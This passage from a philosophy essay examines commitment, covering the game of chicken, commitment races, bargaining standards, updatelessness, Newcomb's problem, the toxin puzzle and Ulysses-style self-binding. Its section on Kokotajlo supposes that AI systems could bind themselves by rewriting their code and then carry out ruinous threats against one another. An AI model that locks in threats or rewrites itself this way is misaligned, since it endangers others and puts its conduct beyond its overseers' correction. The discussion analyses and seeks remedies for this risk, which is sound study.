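|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2 | 1 |
| Go straight | 3 | −10 |

Each driver can either throw out the wheel immediately or look at the other car first. A driver who looks will swerve if the other has no wheel, and two drivers who both look will both swerve. If the other driver acts immediately with probability *s*, the expected payoffs are:

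Throw out the wheel: 3(1 − *s*) − 10*s*

Look first: 2(1 − *s*) + *s*

Throwing out the wheel is better if *s* is less than 1/12, so if each driver expects the other to look first, both will throw out their wheels and crash. In equilibrium, each throws out the wheel with probability 1/12, and their average payoff is about 1.92. They would each get 2 if neither could commit, so the ability to commit leaves both slightly worse off.

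For Kokotajlo, which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on which commits earlier in time. An agent that has thought about the other long enough to discover its commitment will give in to it, so agents have a reason to commit before thinking very much.

He worries that advanced AI systems could do this and then clash, even if each only wanted to deter bullies. Suppose two of them must divide $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of the two gains and gives each $50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same proportion of the most it could get, so the first receives $66.67 and the second $33.33. If the first system has committed to punish anyone who denies it $66.67, and the second to punish anyone who takes more than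 $50, each will treat the other as a bully.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this problem could commit while they still understand too little. They have a reason to think longer, but each also has a reason to commit before the others do. He also argues that AI systems might carry out ruinous threats even if people seldom do. People can't bind themselves at will, but an AI system might do so by changing its code, and some systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, and his argument depends on agents who yield to any commitment they discover, because others have no reason to race to commit against an agent known to ignore threats.

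One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it, so that each party can withdraw its own after seeing the others'. Before either driver threw out the wheel, each would learn that the other wanted to do the same. Without careful rules, the parties will race to confirm their commitments. The delay also works only if they can't commit in some other way.

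Agents can also make their commitments less rigid. Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that an agent who receives an unfair demand should sometimes accept it, but just seldom enough that the other agent doesn't gain by making it. In the example, the second system would accept the first one's demand for $66.67 slightly less than 75% of the time. The first would then expect slightly less than $50, so it would have no incentive to exaggerate what it thinks is fair. If it sincerely thinks $66.67 is fair, they will still fail to agree about a quarter of the time, but that is much better than certain conflict.

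Another approach makes conflict less harmful without changing who gives in. The two drivers might arrange to replace the real crash with a harmless one, while still driving as though it would be real. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves nobody worse off however the drivers would have behaved. It requires each driver to trust that the other won't drive more recklessly once the crash is harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

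In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto argued that updateless choice doesn't make all this unnecessary. An updateless agent doesn't give in just because it has discovered somebody else's commitment, but it follows the policy that looks best by its initial beliefs, and those beliefs may be wrong about the other agents it will meet. Suppose that both drivers are updateless and each begins 95% sure that the other will look first and swerve. The remaining 5% is less than 1/12, so the best policy for each is to go straight whatever it sees. When they meet, each can see that the other won't swerve, but both go straight and crash.

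The drivers could avoid this by learning about each other before they choose a policy. But a driver who learns first can again lose to one who commits without looking, so each still has to decide how much to learn before committing. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he later wrote that he was glad he "couldn't actually commit to anything then".

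## Can outside and inner commitment be kept apart?

Kokotajlo suggested that an AI system might bind itself by changing its own code. Leong counts rewriting one's code as a formal pre-commitment, like signing a contract. But new code changes how the agent decides, and nothing outside the agent then has to enforce the commitment. If the same commitment can look both formal and effective, perhaps the two kinds don't really differ.

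LessWrong's entry on pre-commitment says the only difference is that formal pre-commitment is easier to predict. A secret bond is a counterexample. A perfect predictor can foresee that a woman who follows CDT will take both boxes, or that she will take only one if she has secretly posted a $2,000 bond beforehand. She is equally predictable either way, but the bond changes her choice and makes her $999,000 richer.

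A bond can even make the person who posts it harder to predict. If the holder has only about an even chance of keeping the money when she takes both boxes, her choice depends on exactly how likely she thinks the holder is to enforce the terms. An observer who could safely have predicted two-boxing without the bond now has to guess her estimate.

The claim fits Ruth, who would refuse the psychologist's money with or without a contract, but not anyone who needs the penalty to refuse it.

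### Rewritten code and hired neuroscientists

So far, a commitment has counted as effective if the agent would still do the act without any outside arrangement. For an agent that rewrites its own code, the answer depends on when we imagine removing the arrangement. If the agent had never rewritten itself, it would take both boxes, so its commitment looks formal. But if everything outside the agent vanished just as it reached the boxes, it would still take one. A contract doesn't have this ambiguity, because the woman who needs it would take both boxes whether she had never signed it or a court cancelled it a minute before she chose.

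It is better to apply the test at the moment of acting. Rewriting one's code is then a definite act that produces an effective commitment and that others may be able to detect. Leong's classification describes how the commitment began, and the test describes what now keeps the agent to it. The distinction still holds in this case if one specifies whether it refers to the commitment's origin or to what now maintains it.

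Drugs can work in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story of Derek Parfit's in which a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe expects the robber to kill them all afterwards to protect his getaway, and the police are fifteen minutes away. So he swallows a drug that briefly makes him irrational, and he reels around telling the robber that he loves his children and would like them killed. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave. Although the drug came from outside, the safe stays shut because of how Moe himself now responds to threats.

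Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case. Someone who struggles to keep up her morning walks pays neuroscientists to ensure, through a chip in her brain, that she will decide to go at 7:30 each day. One morning she looks at the dreary weather and her warm coffee and decides to stay on the couch. But at 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes for a walk. Hieronymi argues that a person can be certain of what she will decide and still have to decide it.

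If the chip failed at 7:29, she would stay on the couch, so her commitment is formal. The scientists have changed her decision directly, which is a third way for an outside arrangement to work, besides threatening her with a penalty or locking her out of her living room. She does decide to walk, unlike the bound agent that Schwarz compared to an automaton. So an outside arrangement needn't bypass the agent's decision. An inner one may leave the agent nothing to decide, as when its code simply outputs "one box".

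### Guilt, pride and private bets

Kavka mentioned people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Suppose that the woman with the toxin is one of them, and that breaking such a promise would feel as bad to her as losing $1,500, while a day's illness would be as bad as losing $1,000. In the afternoon she therefore drinks, and CDT and EDT both approve. Because she can foresee this at midnight, she can form the intention and win the million.

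Her commitment is effective by the test, because nothing outside her holds her to it. But her pride works exactly like a bond of $1,500, by making not drinking worse for her. Her case therefore doesn't answer what defenders of resolute choice wanted to know, which was whether she should drink even when not drinking would serve her better. Whether a commitment depends on something outside the agent is a separate question from whether it works by changing the payoffs. A contract depends on something outside her and changes the payoffs, her pride only changes the payoffs, and a resolute policy does neither.

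Even the location of a sanction can be unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among external incentives a promise to a concerned friend to save part of one's pay. The friend is certainly external. But if the friend would do nothing about a broken promise, the incentive is the saver's own dislike of breaking promises, and it would fail with somebody who didn't mind. (A fine also depends on what the agent cares about, but a court can cancel a fine without changing her.)

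Guilt may also be too weak to help. Levy observes that people break promises to themselves more easily than promises to others, and that the guilt feels different. Another problem, which the blog post *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) points out, is that whoever receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. An agent who has promised only herself can therefore release herself, without having to bribe anyone as she would to escape a bond held by someone else.

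The post suggests using self-trust as the stake instead. Someone who breaks a resolution today will find it harder to rely on the next one, and may need an outside constraint where a decision would have been enough. She can't waive this loss, because letting herself off is what damages her self-trust.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie calls such stakes "private side bets". Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, bases willpower on them. Experiments suggest that people value a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay, so a small reward can look better than a larger one when it is very close. Considering several choices together weakens this effect. For illustration, divide each reward by one plus the delay in days, and suppose that someone can have $6 today or $11 tomorrow, and will get the same offer in each of the next two weeks:

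| Offer | Value today of taking $6 | Value today of waiting for $11 |
|---|---|---|
| This week | 6.00 | 5.50 |
| Next week | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| The week after | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| All three | 7.15 | 7.41 |

She takes the $6 if she considers only this week's offer, but waits if she treats it as a test case for all three. Ainslie reports an experiment by Kirby and Guastello in which students facing five weekly choices waited for the larger reward more often when they had to choose for all five weeks at once. Students who chose week by week also waited more often if the researchers suggested that their current choice might indicate what they would choose later. Ainslie regards a personal rule as a habit of treating choices as test cases, and guilt after a lapse as an accurate perception that one's future promises have become less credible.

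He supports this with a thought experiment devised with his colleague John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day starting tomorrow, whatever she does now. Lecture audiences say she then has no incentive to refuse today's cigarette. They say the same if the angel tells her she will never smoke again after today. Refusing seems worthwhile only when it might affect what she does later.

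We can tell a private bet from a resolute policy by asking whether the woman with the toxin would drink if she knew this was the last decision she would ever make. If her only reason to drink is to protect her self-trust, she wouldn't, as *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* concedes, whereas a resolute chooser still would.

Ainslie thinks that people favour one box in Newcomb's problem because they treat it like ordinary temptation, in which people predict their own behaviour. The more often someone has resisted before, the more she expects to gain from resisting today. That may well explain the intuition, but it doesn't justify one-boxing. Resisting temptation today causes a person to expect more of herself tomorrow, whereas taking one box has no effect on a prediction already made. Ainslie himself says that play that is realistic in a repeated game isn't realistic in a single one.

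### Does everything that moves an agent count as a payoff?

In 1993, Nozick suggested that an act can take on the value of what it symbolizes as well as the value of what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this idea, called symbolic utility, to the man who is paid $10,000 each time he raises the setting on his electrical device. After ten steps, he may see the next one as standing for all the later steps, including the agonizing ones, and so refuse to take it.

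An act can have symbolic value without affecting the future. Monterosso's smoker might know that she will never smoke after today and still refuse a cigarette because smoking it stands for being an addict. Someone might also drink the toxin as her last act because drinking it stands for being true to her word. Asking what an agent would do in her last decision therefore doesn't always distinguish an inner reward from a resolute policy.

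One could argue that anyone who keeps a resolution must value keeping it, so resolute choice is always ordinary maximizing. The distinction between policies and payoffs would then disappear, but only because "payoff" would mean whatever moves a person to act. Verbeek attributes a similar view to Elster, who holds that preferring one option to another is just choosing it when offered both. On that view, nobody can act against her preferences. Verbeek instead treats preferences as comparative judgments of value, which a person can fail to act on.

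If Verbeek is right, we can ask whether the woman would still drink the toxin if she would lose no pride, self-trust or symbolic value by not drinking it. This is the same kind of test as cancelling the contract, applied to internal sanctions. The question may have no definite answer for real people, since someone who felt nothing when she broke a resolution might soon stop keeping her resolutions.

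Verbeek also describes how a decision could bind someone without any sanction. His office worker, having decided to walk home past the bar, has reason to ignore a later preference for going in, because he distrusts the judgment he will make in a hurry with his friends calling to him. The decision itself doesn't make home more attractive or the bar less so. This is a good reason not to reconsider outside a noisy bar, but it doesn't help much in front of Newcomb's boxes, where the agent has plenty of time and little reason to suspect an arithmetic mistake.

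According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman has more recently suggested that a plan may put "rational pressure" on a person to change a preference that conflicts with it. If she changes it, then by the time she acts she will want to carry out the plan, and doing so will be ordinary maximizing. Her final choice then looks like that of someone who keeps to a plan for fear of guilt, but that person still wants to abandon the plan and is deterred by the guilt, while Bratman's planner no longer wants to abandon it. Her plan changed her preferences, which then determined her act, so whether she seems to be following a policy or maximizing a payoff depends on which stage one examines.

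### Promises to others and to oneself

The clearest difference between outside and inner commitment may be that only outside commitment can be insincere. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, compares commitments to other people, such as promises, with commitments to oneself, such as intentions. A man can promise to cooperate while planning to defect, and the other player is still entitled to rely on him. It is much harder to see how he could make an insincere commitment to himself. The woman in the toxin puzzle runs into this difficulty when she tries to intend to drink the toxin while planning to change her mind.

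Hinchman notes that a liar's plan can make perfect sense to an accomplice. But Hinchman finds it absurd for tonight's self and next week's self to conspire in the same way to make tomorrow's self drink the toxin, because all three are the same person, who has to be able to trust herself.

Hinchman tests the idea with a revised toxin puzzle. The woman has to give an important lecture tomorrow and has just thought of a serious objection to her argument. If she stops to reconsider whether to drink the toxin, the distraction will be worse for her than the illness would. She will therefore regret reconsidering and won't regret drinking, which satisfies Bratman's no-regret condition. Hinchman argues that she still can't form the intention, because her reasons favour having the intention and not reconsidering it, and none of them favours drinking. He concludes that to intend something, she must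 expect not to regret having trusted the self who decided on it.

Such "trust regret" brings its own sanction, a perplexed and rather creepy feeling about oneself. This sounds like another inner penalty, which a large enough reward should outweigh. But Hinchman thinks the agent would fare no better if a second billionaire offered her another million for keeping the intention without reconsidering it. If so, an intention has to meet a condition that money can't satisfy, whereas any bond will work if it is large enough. This depends, however, on a delicate judgment about one case, and Hinchman judged it the other way in 2003. It isn't hard to imagine someone with a second million at stake drinking the toxin without reconsidering.

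### An iron will

Two kinds of inner commitment are harder to separate from each other. Meacham contrasted extra willpower with extra binding acts, but left open whether an iron will might be a binding act.

The distinction between outside and inner commitment seems to matter for a follower of CDT who hears about Newcomb's problem in advance and resolves to take one box. She departs from the theory if she needs willpower to keep the resolution, but not if resolving is itself a binding act. She takes the same box and wins the same money in both cases.

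Verbeek discusses Scott Shapiro's bolder proposal that every genuine decision removes the alternative. On this view, once the office worker has decided to go home, he can't enter the bar, and any later desire for a beer is a mere wish. Verbeek replies that this would be a "wonderful panacea" for weakness of will. If the man did go in, Shapiro would have to say that he had never genuinely decided. That is implausible for ordinary decisions, which people often break, but this objection doesn't rule out treating a will that never fails as an extra act.

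Outside and inner commitment can lead to different behavior when the agent is surprised. Suppose the clear box turns out to hold $2,000,000. An automaton set to take only the opaque box would leave the money, while a person with an iron will would presumably reconsider. But Meacham's binding acts can cover every possible decision problem, so a bound agent could have instructions for this surprise too. If its instructions always match what the iron-willed agent would do, the two agents will behave identically in every situation.

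An iron will and a private act of self-binding can't be told apart by behaviour, so a predictor has no reason to distinguish them. The difference matters only for judging whether the final act was rational, since an agent who no longer decides anything can't decide badly. But both are inner commitments, so treating them as the same doesn't make it harder to distinguish an inner commitment, such as a resolution, from an outside one, such as a contract.

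### Who holds the enforcer to the task?

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The ropes will hold him only if the crew obey his earlier order over his later pleas, and nothing physically forces them to do so.

The same is true of a bond, which is useless if the holder won't keep the money. Ulysses could promise the sailors a reward for leaving him tied, but then we can ask what commits whoever has to pay it. Every outside commitment can seem to depend either on another outside commitment or on someone who will simply do what he said.

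Physical constraints, such as a machine that shreds the agent's bond, can end this regress. In Homer, wax in the sailors' ears kept the song from tempting them to steer for the rocks, but they still had to obey the order to leave Ulysses tied.

Mutual expectations can also end the regress of enforcers. Verbeek takes an example from Govert den Hartogh, in which a traffic warden on a road without rules signals everyone to keep to the right. Each driver expects the others to keep right and so has a reason to do the same, whether or not anyone enforces the signal. Courts and banks probably depend partly on similar expectations. A clerk carries out an order because he expects trouble from his superiors if he doesn't, and they expect trouble from their own superiors and from the public, so the chain of enforcers can form a circle instead of going on forever.

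But no driver gains by crossing to the left, whereas a bondholder can gain $400 by cancelling the bond. A firm that refuses the bribe to protect its future business might accept it in its last week of trading. At that point, the agent's formal commitment depends on the holder's effective commitment, because she needs a holder who would keep to the terms with nothing to gain by it.

This makes the distinction relative to a person without abolishing it. The holder's honesty is an outside arrangement for the agent, but for the holder it is part of how he decides. The regress does undermine the hope that contracts could let people do without effective commitment altogether. Some contracts can, where a machine or a stable set of expectations enforces them, but many rely on somebody's habit of doing the job properly.

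The agent need not have arranged the commitment herself. Rothwell (2025) argues in *Ulysses Rebound* that both sides in the debate over constitutional precommitment wrongly assume a real commitment must be self-imposed. On the definition used here, a law passed before someone's birth can commit her as firmly as a contract she signed.

Something outside an agent may also be part of her self-control. In *Ulysses' will*, Paglieri holds that using outside constraints shows self-control but not willpower. He also considers whether using them moves part of a person's self-control into the world, in line with the hypothesis that minds can extend beyond the body. The ropes might then belong to Ulysses's self-control as much as his good intentions do. But a sailor could still cut them without changing anything in Ulysses's head, and Ulysses would then make for the rocks.
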